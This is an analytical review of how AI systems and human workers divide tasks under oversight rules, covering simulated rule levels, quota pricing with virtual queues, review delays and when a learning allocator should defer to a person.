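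In the software simulation, cost rose with each increase in oversight. It was 23% higher at L3 than at L0, and 51% higher at L4, while quality fell from 0.50 to 0.41. In the factory simulation, cost rose and fell within a €12 range and was lowest at L3, where fatigue was also lowest.

Up to L3, supervised work replaced most of the lost autonomous work. In software, the supervised share rose from 17% at L0 to 54% at L2 and 88% at L3. Pelechano and colleagues conclude that rules turn autonomous work into supervised work instead of handing it back to people. But at L4, the supervised share in software fell to 70%. The other 30% includes the requirements and architecture work that L4 reserves for a person, which helps to explain the jump in fatigue.

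### Why the factory got cheaper

Stricter oversight saved money in the simulated factory because it shifted work from the person, whose time costs €32 an hour, to the machine, which costs €8 an hour. Without rules, 42% of the factory's subtasks ran in human-only, copilot or peer mode, where the person nominally does at least half of the work. At L3 only 14% did, because forcing supervised mode also ruled out those modes. The software team began with only 28% of its subtasks in the human-heavy modes and more than half in autonomous mode, so the same kind of rule mostly added human work there.

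Pelechano and colleagues reasonably call the factory result workload buffering. But the simulation has no reviewer who catches particular errors, so the saving of €8 a batch is not evidence that checking prevents bad parts.

### What the simulator assumes

Giving every task to the AI was the cheapest policy in all eight scenarios that Pelechano and colleagues tried. In the standard software scenario it cost €39 per feature, about a quarter of LinUCB's best figure. In the factory it cost €65 per batch. The policy was cheapest mainly because of how they set up the two workers.

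| | Person alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software: quality | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Software: hours per cycle | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Software: price per hour | €50 | €2 |
| Factory: quality | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Factory: hours per cycle | 40.2 | 17.4 |
| Factory: price per hour | €32 | €8 |

The simulator draws each quality score from a bell curve whose mean is a weighted sum of the subtask's five scores. In the simulation, tired people do worse work, and the person working alone reaches the maximum fatigue of 1.0, so 0.17 is the score of someone exhausted. Even so, it is a strong assumption that a software engineer does a third as well as the AI, takes two and a half times as long, and costs 25 times as much per hour. That assumption largely determines in advance whether human involvement will look expensive.

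LinUCB was far from learning how good the AI was. With no rules, it gave only just over half of the software work to the AI alone. The comparison of rule levels therefore shows how rules affect an allocator that is still far from the best policy in its simulator. Rules might reduce a well-trained allocator's performance more, because they would block well-founded choices.

### How much could LinUCB learn?

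Eight cycles of four subtasks require 32 decisions. The starting heuristic makes the first 12, and LinUCB makes the other 20. LinUCB has to learn 25 weights, five for each of five modes, from fewer than 25 results.

The published results don't fit 32 decisions, however. Giving all software work to the person has a total regret of 51.92, which would average 1.62 per decision. Rewards under the HAAS formula must lie between 0.04 and 1.04, so no decision can lose more than 1. The shares of work in each mode at L3 and L4 also match whole multiples of 1/154 in software and 1/131 in the factory, to the two decimals given. Most likely each cycle contains four features or batches, each made up of several subtasks, which would also explain why the cost per cycle is four times the cost per feature. LinUCB would then make about 80 to 100 decisions of its own, which is more than 20 but still few for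 learning 25 weights from a noisy reward.

Longer runs show some signs of learning. Over 16 cycles, L2 became cheaper than L0 in both settings, at €157 against €159 in software and €130 against €136 in the factory. Fatigue was also lower under L2, at 0.61 against 0.71 in software and 0.73 against 0.86 in the factory. L4 remained the most expensive of the three. Pelechano and colleagues take this to mean that part of the early cost of rules is friction, which fades as the learner adapts to the modes it can still use.

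That is plausible. The supervised share at L2 hardly changed between the short and long runs, so the cap did not simply loosen as experience grew. But there was no matching run in which LinUCB stopped learning, so it's hard to separate the effect of learning from everything else that changes over 16 cycles. The advantage in software is also only 1.5%, and quality is slightly lower. The long runs also leave out L3, which was the factory's best level over eight cycles. These results support giving moderate rules a longer trial, but they don't show that moderate rules are best.

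In a wider comparison over 16 cycles, the ranking of strategies stayed the same in seven of the eight scenarios. Pelechano and colleagues report that the gap in working time between rule-bound LinUCB and AI-only work narrowed by one to two hours per cycle, but in their own example, a software deadline crunch, it narrowed by 2.5 hours, from 11.8 to 9.3.

### Conflicting results for the same comparison

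Switching on the L2 rules raised LinUCB's cost slightly in the 30-seed factory runs, from €147 to €151 a batch, but lowered it by a larger amount in a separate 10-seed sweep, from €170 to €151.

Chance is a poor explanation, because results vary little between seeds. In the 30-seed runs without rules, the middle half of the results lay between 24.6 and 24.9 hours per cycle. The ablation runs, which have the same costs as the sweep, averaged 27.0 hours without rules. A third set of runs, also with 10 seeds, came within €1 of the 30-seed figures. Some setting other than the seeds must have changed. Pelechano and colleagues tuned the simulator's defaults, including the reward weights and LinUCB's exploration constant. Mixing runs from before and after tuning would produce this pattern, but it is only a guess that this happened.

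The conflict also affects the finding that the best rule level depends on the scenario. In the runs that compared all five levels, L0 (no rules) did best in four scenarios, which were standard software work, software maintenance, the software deadline crunch and the factory's new product launch. L3 did best in the other four, which were complex software work and the factory's standard production, quality crisis and scheduled stop. But in the 10-seed sweep, L2 beat L0 in two of the scenarios where L0 had done best in the five-level runs.

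| Scenario | Five-level runs: L0, the winner | Sweep: no rules | Sweep: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software deadline crunch | €177 | €255 | €217 |
| New factory product | €145 | €172 | €164 |

The even split between L0 and L3 should not be taken literally. The cost of nominally the same allocator differed between experiments by €23 in the standard factory scenario and €34 in the standard software one. The differences of €8 between L0 and L3 in the factory, and of €2 and €6 between L0 and L2 in the longer runs, are therefore too small to rely on. L4's extra €82 per feature in software is much harder to attribute to that variation.

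The shift from autonomous to supervised work does not depend on these cost figures, because the rules block autonomous work and often require supervised work. The same shift should occur in any system with similar rules. It also seems safe to conclude that how much the shift helps or hurts depends on the setting, since both sets of experiments show this, though they disagree about which settings benefit.

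More seeds would not resolve the conflict. Pelechano and colleagues ran one significance test, comparing unrestricted LinUCB with AI-only work. AI-only work had lower regret in all 30 pairs of runs, which gives p < 0.001 and an effect size of 0.87, the highest value this measure can reach with 30 pairs. They call the effect large, but the measure reflects how consistent the difference was, not how big it was.

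Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, raise a more general objection to such tests, which is that anyone running a simulation can make almost any difference significant by adding runs. They propose adding runs only until the estimated variance of each outcome stabilizes. HAAS's results vary so little between seeds that 30 are probably plenty, but running more seeds cannot show whether the simulator's fixed numbers resemble a real workplace.

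### Regret and the oracle

HAAS does not measure regret against the best of its five modes. For each subtask it takes the better of two alternatives, the person alone and the AI alone under the same conditions, and subtracts the reward the allocator actually earned:

$$\text{regret} = \max\bigl(0,\ \max(R_{\text{person}}, R_{\text{AI}}) - R_{\text{actual}}\bigr).$$

A shared mode that beats both alternatives gets a regret of zero and no extra credit.

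The experiments also include an "oracle", which knows every outcome in advance and picks the mode with the highest reward. Even so, its total regret in software is higher than that of AI-only work, at 4.71 against 4.10. Pelechano and colleagues explain that the two measures use different references. The oracle chooses among all five modes, and when it occasionally picks one other than the AI alone, that choice can count as regret even where it improves quality. Its successes with shared modes cannot offset that regret.

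This explanation is incomplete. The five modes include both of the alternatives in the regret formula, so an oracle that maximised the same reward under the same conditions could never do worse than either and would have zero regret. Positive regret means the two calculations differ somewhere else, perhaps in their random draws or in how they count well-being. The oracle is therefore not a reliable upper bound for the other strategies. It also chooses one subtask at a time, without considering how tired the person will be for the next.

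Pelechano and colleagues also removed one component at a time, and the results show a deeper problem with regret as a measure. Removing the rules in the factory raised the cost per cycle from €604 to €679, the working time from 24.9 to 27.0 hours and fatigue from 0.89 to almost 1.0, while quality barely changed. Regret fell from 11.3 to 9.1, even though the factory did worse or no better on every other measure.

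This can happen because HAAS judges each decision against alternatives for a person who is already tired. If earlier assignments caused that fatigue, the alternatives get worse along with the actual result, and the gap between them can shrink. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, gives an example of the same problem. If a person's performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while their performance without it falls from 80 to 70, the apparent benefit of the AI grows from 10 to 15 although performance is worse in both cases. Heydari proposes comparing whole policies from the same starting point and letting each one produce its own history. For HAAS, that means comparing total cost, quality and fatigue over a run and giving the regret column little weight.

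Fatigue influences these results more than any other part of the human model. When Pelechano and colleagues switched it off, quality rose from about 0.45 to 0.51 in both settings. Removing trust had a smaller effect, saving about two hours per cycle.

### The "responsible" screen

Pelechano and colleagues also checked each run against two sets of criteria. An "acceptable" run has adequate quality, keeps fatigue and skill loss within limits, includes a minimum of human participation and breaks no rules. A "responsible" run must also avoid monotony, keep people involved in valuable work and use shared modes for risky tasks. In the factory, with the standard reward, 53% of LinUCB runs with L2 rules met the responsible criteria, compared with none of those without rules.

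Part of that gap is built in, because L2 bars the AI from doing risky tasks alone and the screen rewards runs in which people and AI share them. The result confirms that the rules work as intended, but it is not independent evidence that the resulting work is more responsible.

The other half of the rule-bound runs failed, probably because of fatigue. The table lists the factory runs for three versions of the reward, in order of mean fatigue.

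| What the reward counts | Rules | Mean fatigue | Acceptable | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, time | None | 0.850 | 100% | 0% |
| Quality, time, cost, well-being | L2 | 0.889 | 53% | 53% |
| Quality, cost, time | L2 | 0.891 | 50% | 50% |
| Cost, time | L2 | 0.899 | 33% | 33% |
| Quality, time, cost, well-being | None | 0.926 | 13% | 0% |
| Quality, cost, time | None | 0.930 | 3% | 0% |

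The acceptable rate falls steadily as fatigue rises, which suggests a cut-off at about 0.89. Because the runs cluster tightly around that value, an increase of 0.01 in mean fatigue goes with a drop in the acceptable rate from 53% to 33%. A slightly different cut-off could have passed nearly all of the rule-bound runs or nearly none. AI-only runs never pass because they have no human participation.

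### Checking the assumptions against real work

Pelechano and colleagues also tried replacing the simulated agent with real AI models. In preliminary runs with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two small and now outdated models, the strategies ranked in the same order and quality fell by only 0.05 to 0.06. These were single-seed runs, and the person was still simulated. The results offer some reassurance about the AI half of the benchmark, but they don't test the human half, which contains the most doubtful numbers.

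The quality gap in real software projects is far smaller than threefold. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 proposed changes to the files that configure servers, networks and access rights. Maintainers merged 79% of the changes from people, 76% of those that agents submitted openly, and 87% of those that developers or bots submitted with traces of an agent's work. Within the same project, the two kinds of agent change did worse than human ones, by 10 and 4 percentage points respectively. In 2,645 matched pairs, agents and people introduced wasteful configuration patterns about equally often, in 10.4% and 10.3% of changes.

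The balance also varies with the type of work. For adjustments to existing settings, Barrak and colleagues found almost no difference between human changes and those with agent traces. For version upgrades, project maintainers merged agent-assisted changes 12 percentage points less often, partly because automatic clean-up had closed some of them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow software, found a result further from the HAAS assumption. Outside reviewers approved 53% of human changes and 35% of agent changes.

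None of these figures can directly replace the 0.17 and 0.51 in HAAS. The decision to merge a change doesn't measure its quality, developers choose which jobs to give an agent, and some "human" changes may contain AI work that left no trace. To set the two numbers properly, an organisation would need to have people and agents do comparable tasks separately and judge the results by the same standard. If people's results were closer to the agents' than the current numbers imply, the penalty for strict rules in software would probably shrink, because each hour of human work would add more quality.

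The lower fatigue at L3, the most attractive part of the factory result, also needs checking because the HAAS fatigue formula has no term for the strain of reviewing somebody else's work. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, surveyed 1,488 US workers about that strain. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that work requiring close oversight of AI was associated with 14% more mental effort and 12% more mental fatigue. These self-reported answers don't prove that oversight caused the fatigue, but they run counter to the simulated drop in fatigue.

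*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recommends using simulated teams to sharpen hypotheses before studies with people. The factory result suggests a good hypothesis to test, that moving inspectors from shared work to supervision will leave them less tired. A factory could try both arrangements on comparable shifts and measure fatigue and missed defects. If checking is more tiring than assumed in HAAS, inspectors could be worse off under L3 than with no rules.

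## How does an allocator share out limited human time?

Oversight rules can call for more human work than an organisation has people to do. If a company's engineers can take only one ticket in ten, the allocator has to decide which tickets to give them. Wu and colleagues model such a limit by giving each agent $a$, human or AI, a target fraction $\alpha_a$ of all tasks over the long run. The fractions add up to 1, and for this company they would be 0.9 for the AI and 0.1 for the engineers. Wu and colleagues then work out which assignment earns the most reward while meeting those targets.

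### A price for each agent's time

They prove that the best policy puts a fixed price on each agent's time. A task with features $x$ goes to

$$\phi^*(x) = \arg\max_a \{\mu_a(x) - \lambda_a\},$$

where $\mu_a(x)$ is the agent's expected reward on that task and $\lambda_a$ is its price. Economists call this a shadow price. Nobody pays it, but it measures what a little more of that agent's capacity would be worth.

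The proof is short. Attach a multiplier $\lambda_a$ to each agent's limit and add the limits to the objective, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a P(a \mid x)\,(\mu_a(x) - \lambda_a)\Big] + \sum_a \lambda_a \alpha_a,$$

where $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives the task to agent $a$. The second sum is the same for every policy. The first is an average over tasks, and the choice on one task has no effect on the others, so the best policy simply picks the highest price-adjusted reward each time. It remains to set the prices so that each agent's share comes out on target.

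With one AI and one person, the rule gives the person the 10% of tickets on which their advantage over the AI is largest. Suppose engineers do better than the AI on 30% of tickets, but by 0.25 or more on only 10%. The cutoff is then an advantage of 0.25, so a ticket on which an engineer would do better by only 0.15 goes to the AI.

If the AI is better at everything, the person still gets a tenth of the work, made up of the tickets where the AI's lead is smallest. Because the shares add up to 1, limiting the AI's share also guarantees people a minimum share. That suits an organisation that wants a minimum of human involvement. An organisation that is only short of engineers would want just the limit on human work, and Wu and colleagues also tried a version in which one agent has no limit and can take whatever the others don't.

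The gain from matching depends on how often the better agent changes from ticket to ticket and how large the advantage is. Suppose the person is better by 0.3 on a tenth of tickets and the AI is better by 0.2 on the rest. Assigning tickets at random in the same proportions sends 9% of them to the AI when the person is better, and another 9% to the person when the AI is better. Compared with the best policy, this loses an average of $0.09 \times 0.3 + 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.045$ per ticket.

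### Estimating the price with a virtual queue

A real allocator knows neither the expected rewards nor the prices. It can learn the rewards with a contextual bandit. For the prices, Wu and colleagues use a virtual queue, which is a running tally of how far each agent is over its share and not a line of waiting tasks:

$$Q_{t+1,a} = \max(0,\; Q_{t,a} + I_{t,a} - \alpha_a).$$

Here $I_{t,a}$ is 1 if agent $a$ got task $t$ and 0 otherwise. The next task goes to the agent with the highest $\hat\mu_a(x) - \eta Q_{t,a}$, where $\hat\mu_a(x)$ is the current reward estimate and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

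In an example with the 90% and 10% shares and a penalty strength of 0.5, the AI's expected reward is 0.2 higher than the person's for a run of tickets. Each ticket the AI gets adds $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ to its queue. The person's queue stays at zero until they get a ticket.

| Ticket | AI's queue | AI's lead after the penalty | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | AI |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | AI |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | AI |
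| 4 | 0.3 | 0.05 | AI |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | AI (tie) |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.05 | Person |

The sixth ticket empties the AI's queue and raises the person's to 0.9, which now counts against the person. If ties always go to the AI, the person next gets tickets 14, 23 and 33, then every tenth ticket after that. The AI's lead can also vary from ticket to ticket. If it had led by only 0.1 on the fourth ticket, the penalty of 0.15 would have sent that ticket to the person.

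The penalty strength affects how soon the person gets a ticket. At a strength of 0.05, the AI would take the first 41 tickets, while at 5 the person would get the second. A very strong penalty makes the agents take turns with little regard for their skills. In a test on medical images, a strength of 5 brought the error close to that of random assignment.

Wu and colleagues prove that with two agents and a strength $\eta$ of 0.5, neither agent's task count differs from its target by more than eight tasks, however bad the reward estimates are. Their guarantee on reward is much weaker because the regret bound includes a term of $\eta$ per task. At this strength, the term allows a loss of up to 0.5 per task on a scale from 0 to 1, so it guarantees very little. For a stream of 5,000 tasks, the strength suggested by their theory is 0.02, which reduces the term to 0.02 per task but allows the counts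 to differ from their targets by as many as 104 tasks.

The queue estimated the price well in a simulation with known expertise and target shares of 0.3 and 0.7. After 5,000 tasks, the average shares were 0.300 and 0.700. The price difference estimated from the queues was 0.471, and the true difference was 0.481.

### How much the matching gained

Wu and colleagues tested the method on eight collections of classification tasks, shuffling each one 100 times. Assigning tasks by context led to fewer errors than assigning them randomly in the same proportions, at every division of work they tried. The reduction ranged from 0.6 percentage points, in predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon, to 10.7 points, in predicting which bank customers would open a term deposit.

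For Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, Wu and colleagues trained two classifiers to detect tumours, each on images from a different hospital, and tested both on images from a third. Each classifier alone had an error rate of 31%. With equal shares, the learning allocator had an error rate of about 23%, although it received only a single number summarising each image's colour and brightness. An offline benchmark without limits on shares reached 16%. The limits explain little of that gap, because the benchmark split the work roughly in half anyway. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the allocator having to learn while it assigned images. Some of it must also come from the benchmark learning from the same images used to score it, which is why they call the benchmark optimistic.

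Both agents in that test are machines. Only ImageNet16H, a collection of people's answers about distorted photographs, supplied a human agent. Wu and colleagues paired the recorded answers of one annotator with an image classifier. Assigning tasks by context, here the amount of distortion, reduced the error by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The 2,000 tasks were 200 photographs repeated ten times, so the narrow error bars reflect reshuffling, not variety among people or pictures. Recorded answers also don't capture how a person's accuracy falls with fatigue over a long day. The result shows that the method can exploit one person's pattern of strengths, but not that it can manage a team.

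Greedy choice did about as well as Thompson sampling in these tests, even though a greedy allocator can easily get stuck on a bad option. Wu and colleagues think the likely reason is the required shares, which force some exploration. When the allocator neglects one agent, the other agent's queue grows until the neglected one gets work again, and the new results can correct a poor estimate. But this works only if every assignment produces a result. In the system that Saketos and colleagues study, an AI answer can be judged correct or incorrect only after an expert reviews it, and a greedy version of their method did badly.

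Waiting briefly before assigning tasks can also improve the match. On the bank data, assigning tasks in batches of 100 reduced the error modestly, because the allocator could compare tasks competing for the same agent. Very large batches did worse, since the allocator learned nothing until each batch was finished. A company could collect non-urgent tickets overnight and assign them together in the morning.

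### Shares, budgets and live queues

A fixed share of tasks can take people different amounts of time. One ticket in ten may be a light load in a quiet week and an impossible one after a bad release. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) sets a total budget instead. Its allocator is a contextual bandit with two arms, a person and a model. Each deferral to the person uses between 0 and 1 unit of the budget, the model's decisions use none, and the total over a known number of tasks must stay within the budget. The allocator therefore has to estimate both whether the person would do better and whether the improvement justifies the budget it would use.

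Unlike the fixed shares, a budget can go unused if the AI is good enough, and the allocator can save it for a difficult month. But if it runs out early, every remaining task goes to the model. That is a serious weakness for oversight, because the end of human involvement would depend on how hard the earlier tasks happened to be.

Reid and colleagues treat two cases. In one, the allocator sees only the result of whichever it chose, the model or the person. In the other, it also sees how the model would have done on tasks that went to the person, so the company can monitor the model without relying on it. Wu and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they describe this earlier work as requiring the results of both the model and the person on every task. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) make a fairer criticism, that Reid and colleagues' method assumes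 a generalized linear model of performance, which is often too restrictive. Their own "budget" limits how many expert answers a developer collects while *training* a deferral rule, not how much work people receive once the rule is in use. Their method needed fewer than 40% of the usual queries for the same accuracy.

An allocator can tell from a live queue whether anyone is free now, which it can't tell from a share or a budget. It then defers less readily as the backlog grows. In the main experiments of Saketos and colleagues, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting query. The expert finishes a review in 35% of rounds. With these settings, the best policy never defers an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when the queue is empty. The queue is full once eight queries are waiting, and the model's answer then goes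 out however doubtful it is.

In *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026), the allocator controls how much work queues up for one person and which work that person does next. One task arrives per time slot and goes first to a chatbot. The allocator chooses how much to spend on the chatbot's attempt, and the chance of success rises in proportion to the spending. A task the chatbot fails to resolve joins a queue for its type, and the person works on one queue at a time. At first, the allocator doesn't know how good the chatbot is at each type of task or how long the person takes.

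The paper's method, UCB-DPP, combines the optimistic estimates of UCB with drift-plus-penalty, a technique from network control. In each slot, it weighs the expected growth of the queues against the cost of the action. In this model, the allocator follows roughly two rules. It pays for the chatbot when the backlog for that type of task, multiplied by the chatbot's estimated success rate, is large enough to justify the expense. It assigns the person to the queue with the largest product of backlog and completion rate.

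The cheapest long-run plan can put more chatbot effort into tasks where the chatbot usually fails. Suppose 90% of tasks are password resets, which the chatbot resolves 90% of the time at full effort and a person finishes in two slots on average. The other 10% are billing disputes, which the chatbot resolves 30% of the time at full effort and a person finishes in eight. A unit of spending then saves $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ slots of human time on resets and $0.3 \times 8 = 2.4$ on disputes, so the plan uses the chatbot at full effort on disputes and at only 84% effort on resets. This makes sense if a failed attempt does no harm beyond its cost. Montanari and colleagues assume this, since every failure in their model goes on to a person. The model leaves out disputes that the chatbot closes with a wrong answer but that are counted as resolved.

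Montanari and colleagues prove that the regret of UCB-DPP grows no faster than $K\sqrt{T}$ for $K$ task types and $T$ tasks, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that the human queues are "mean-rate stable", meaning the expected backlog divided by elapsed time goes to zero. Both results require enough human capacity to handle the chatbot's failures when the chatbot works at full effort. Mean-rate stability doesn't limit how long a task can wait. A backlog that grew with the square root of time would be mean-rate stable, even though it could pass 100 tasks after 10,000 slots and keep growing. The evidence so far comes from simulations on synthetic cases, in which UCB-DPP beat simpler policies.

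### Where a quota sends people

All these methods give people the work where human time yields the most measured reward, which is not necessarily the most dangerous work. Suppose the reward is 1 for a ticket that works and 0 for one that fails, and the company has an engineer free for one of these two tickets.

| Ticket | AI succeeds | Engineer succeeds | Engineer's advantage | Cost of a failure | Expected saving |
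|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague feature request | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | €50 | €15 |
| Change to payment code | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | €20,000 | €400 |

The allocator gives the engineer the feature request, and the payment change goes live without review. A manager who checks the quota will find that people handled exactly 10% of tickets, as required. The quota sets only the average share of tasks that people handle and doesn't ensure that a person handles any particular one, so a regulator or customer who is told that "a person handles one case in ten" learns very little about the risky cases.

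One reply is to include the stakes in the reward. If the allocator counts euros instead of successes, the payment change wins by €400 to €15. *Cost Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* describes one such method, DeCCaF, for settings where false alarms and missed cases have different costs. DeCCaF estimates each person's chance of error from past decisions, then uses constraint programming to find the assignment with the lowest total cost of errors within everyone's capacity. The costs are hard to get right. In the example, the payment change would lose again if somebody put its failure cost at €500.

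Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, calculates when a gain outweighs such a cost. Suppose an action usually gains $G$ but with probability $\varepsilon$ breaks a rule, for which the designer sets a penalty $M$. A system that maximises expected reward prefers the action to doing nothing whenever

$$(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}.$$

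With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1,000, the system accepts any risk below about one in a thousand. That may be right for a loss the company can insure, but it is wrong for something the law forbids, and a larger penalty only lowers the threshold.

The other reply is to combine the quota with hard rules that bar autonomous mode for dangerous tasks, and to let the allocator share out the human time that remains. Tasks sent to people by the rules must then count towards the same quota as those sent by the allocator. If the rules send 6% of tickets to engineers, who have time for 10%, the allocator can send them only another 4%. With virtual queues, the natural approach is to add the forced tickets to the engineers' queue as well, which raises the penalty for assigning them anything else. The eight-task guarantee would no longer apply, since its proof assumes that the allocator can always choose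 any agent. If the rules send engineers 12% of tickets, no penalty can bring the total down to 10%, so the company must hire, relax a rule or let work wait.

Probably most organisations need both replies, with rules for the harms they will not accept and costs for the rest.

### Review that comes too late

Sending the right task to a person is not enough if they reach it too late. Besanson treats the EU AI Act's requirement of effective human oversight as a question about waiting times. Every action that needs approval gets a reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo it without mounting costs. If the expected wait for a reviewer is longer than this window, the review is ineffective, even though a person eventually looks at the case. Besanson calls escalation without such a time limit "deferred autonomy".

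The wait depends on staffing. In the standard queueing model that Besanson uses, with $c$ reviewers who each finish $s$ reviews an hour and $v$ requests arriving an hour, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{cs - v},$$

where $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the chance that a new request finds every reviewer busy. Take one reviewer who needs two minutes per request. At 15 requests an hour the average wait is two minutes, at 25 it is ten, and at 28 it is 28. A rule that sends a few more cases to a person can thus make review useless for many of the cases it already covered, so nobody should set the threshold for escalation without knowing how many reviewers are on duty.

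Besanson's example is an agent that issues purchase orders. Any order of €50,000 or more waits for a manager to approve, change or refuse it, and the system refuses it if no decision comes within ten minutes. In the earlier example, the average wait at 25 requests an hour would be the full ten minutes. Even at 15 an hour, about 4% of requests would wait longer than that.

In the model of Saketos and colleagues, a full queue releases the AI's answer, which is the opposite of refusing by default. Their choice is tolerable for a routine customer question, but for a large payment it would remove oversight when reviewers are busiest. Refusing can also cause harm, since a supplier may go unpaid or a fix for a live outage may sit in the queue. Where restoring the last working version is not enough, an organisation needs a reviewer whose time no allocator can assign to anything else.

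## When should an allocator hand a task to a person while it is still learning?

Quotas and prices for human time rely on reward estimates, which are poor when an allocator is new. One remedy is to ask a person whenever the estimate behind the next decision is too uncertain. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for contextual bandits. Its arms are actions rather than collaboration modes. Suppose a service has failed overnight, and an agent can restart it, restore the last working version or apply a patch. MixUCB either picks one of the three itself or asks an engineer to pick.

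### MixUCB step by step

The learner keeps a confidence set, which contains every reward function that still fits the evidence within a stated margin. One round goes as follows.

1. The learner reads the context.
2. For each action, it finds the highest reward that any function in the set allows. It prefers the action with the highest of these optimistic estimates, as any UCB method does.
3. For that action only, it also finds the lowest reward the set allows. The gap $w$ is the optimistic estimate minus this pessimistic one.
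4. If $w$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, the learner asks the person and the person's choice takes effect. Otherwise, the learner carries out its own choice.
5. It updates the confidence set. Its own actions produce rewards to learn from. A person's choice is evidence too, because people tend to choose what works, so the learner keeps only functions that fit both the rewards and the choices.

Say the learner prefers to restore the last version, and its two estimates for that action are 0.85 and 0.55. The gap of 0.30 is above the threshold of 0.20, so it calls the engineer. A month later, the estimates for a similar failure are 0.78 and 0.62. The gap of 0.16 is below the threshold, so the agent acts alone.

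The gap limits how bad that decision can be. If the true reward function is in the set, restoring is worth at least 0.62 and no action is worth more than 0.78, the highest optimistic estimate. Restoring is therefore at most 0.16 worse than the best action. In general, Su and colleagues prove that the expected reward of an action taken without asking is never below that of the best action by more than the threshold.

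The rule also makes the allocator consult a person unnecessarily. If restarting and patching could be worth at most 0.50 in the first case, restoring would certainly be best, but the allocator would still wake the engineer because of the 0.30 gap.

### What the person provides

Su and colleagues define three types of feedback.

| Type | What the learner receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The person's action | A doctor takes over and the learner never finds out how the patient did |
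| II | The person's action and its reward | An operator guides a robot, which observes whether the grip worked |
| III | A predicted reward for every action | An expert with full information rates all the options |

For Types I and II, they model an imperfect expert who picks action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid x) \propto \exp(\kappa f^*(x,a)),$$

where $f^*$ is the true expected reward and $\kappa$ measures the expert's skill. At $\kappa = 0$ the choice is random. If the three actions are worth 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, an expert with $\kappa = 1$ picks the best one 44% of the time, and an expert with $\kappa = 10$ picks it 95% of the time. For Type III, they assume that the predictions are right on average. People in this model are unlikely to make expensive mistakes unless they are bad at everything. It has no room for an engineer who is excellent in general and confidently wrong about one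 kind of fault.

### The bounds

The number of requests over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{10\,\beta\, d}{\tau^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights to learn and $\beta$, which is at least 1, sets the width of the confidence set and grows roughly as $d\log T$. Halving the threshold quadruples the bound. The total regret is the loss on the rounds the learner handles alone plus $c$ for each request, where $c$ is the expected loss from the person's imperfect choice. With the threshold that Su and colleagues recommend, regret grows no faster than $(c\,d^2T^2)^{1/3}$. This is no worse than LinUCB's guarantee if $c$ is at most of order $d/\sqrt{T}$, so over a longer run the person has to be better for the comparison to hold.

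All this assumes that expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, that the confidence set always contains the true function, and that experts behave as modelled. Su and colleagues' formula for $c$ is also wrong for skilled experts. With three actions and $\kappa = 5$, the formula caps the expert's average loss at 0.013. If the actions are worth 1, 0.7 and 0.7, however, an expert with $\kappa = 5$ picks a worse one 31% of the time and loses 0.093 on average. The regret bounds still hold if $c$ is the actual loss.

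### What the experiments found

Su and colleagues ran each test for about 300 rounds with five random seeds, and simulated every expert. On synthetic data with three actions, the Type I learner stopped querying the expert after about 100 rounds and the other two in fewer than 30. None of them showed the very low or negative rewards that LinUCB earned early when acting alone. But only the Type III learner beat LinUCB on total reward. The other two did worse because they carried out the choices of a noisy expert with $\kappa = 1$.

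The real data covered a robot choosing among six ways to skewer food, heart disease records from 297 patients, and 120 medical images in six classes. On these data, the Type I and II versions did about as well as LinUCB or better. The simulated expert always gave the correct label on the two medical datasets, so some of that success came from handing tasks to an expert who made no mistakes. Performance also fluctuated when the requests stopped, and took up to 100 rounds, a third of the run, to settle.

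The theory is little help in planning for this many tasks. The robot problem has 30 weights and a threshold of 0.5, for which the bound allows at least 1,200 requests in a run of 300 rounds. Su and colleagues chose the thresholds and confidence widths by hand to keep the sets a reasonable size. This is normal practice, but it means their safety guarantee does not strictly cover these runs.

### Is it safe for requests to fade?

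Requests fade because the confidence set shrinks as data accumulate. For a single confidence set in a linear model, the gap is

$$w = 2\sqrt{\beta\; x^\top V^{-1} x},$$

where $V$ adds up the features of past tasks in the same way as LinUCB's matrix. If every task is of one type and $\beta = 1$, the gap after $n$ results is $2/\sqrt{n+1}$, and at a threshold of 0.20 the requests stop after 100 results. The rewards don't appear in the formula. A hundred successes and a hundred failures shrink the gap equally, and so do a hundred results that the model predicted badly.

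A small gap is therefore poor evidence that the model is right. In the earlier example, the agent fails on tickets that are both long and vague. Suppose it succeeds on 10% of those but on 90% of tickets that are plain, only long or only vague, and the learner has seen 400 tickets of each kind except the combination. A linear model with one feature for length and one for vagueness predicts a success rate of about 0.90 for the first long, vague ticket, with a gap of 0.17. With a threshold of 0.20, that gap is small enough for the agent to go ahead alone on a type of ticket it has never attempted and will usually get wrong.

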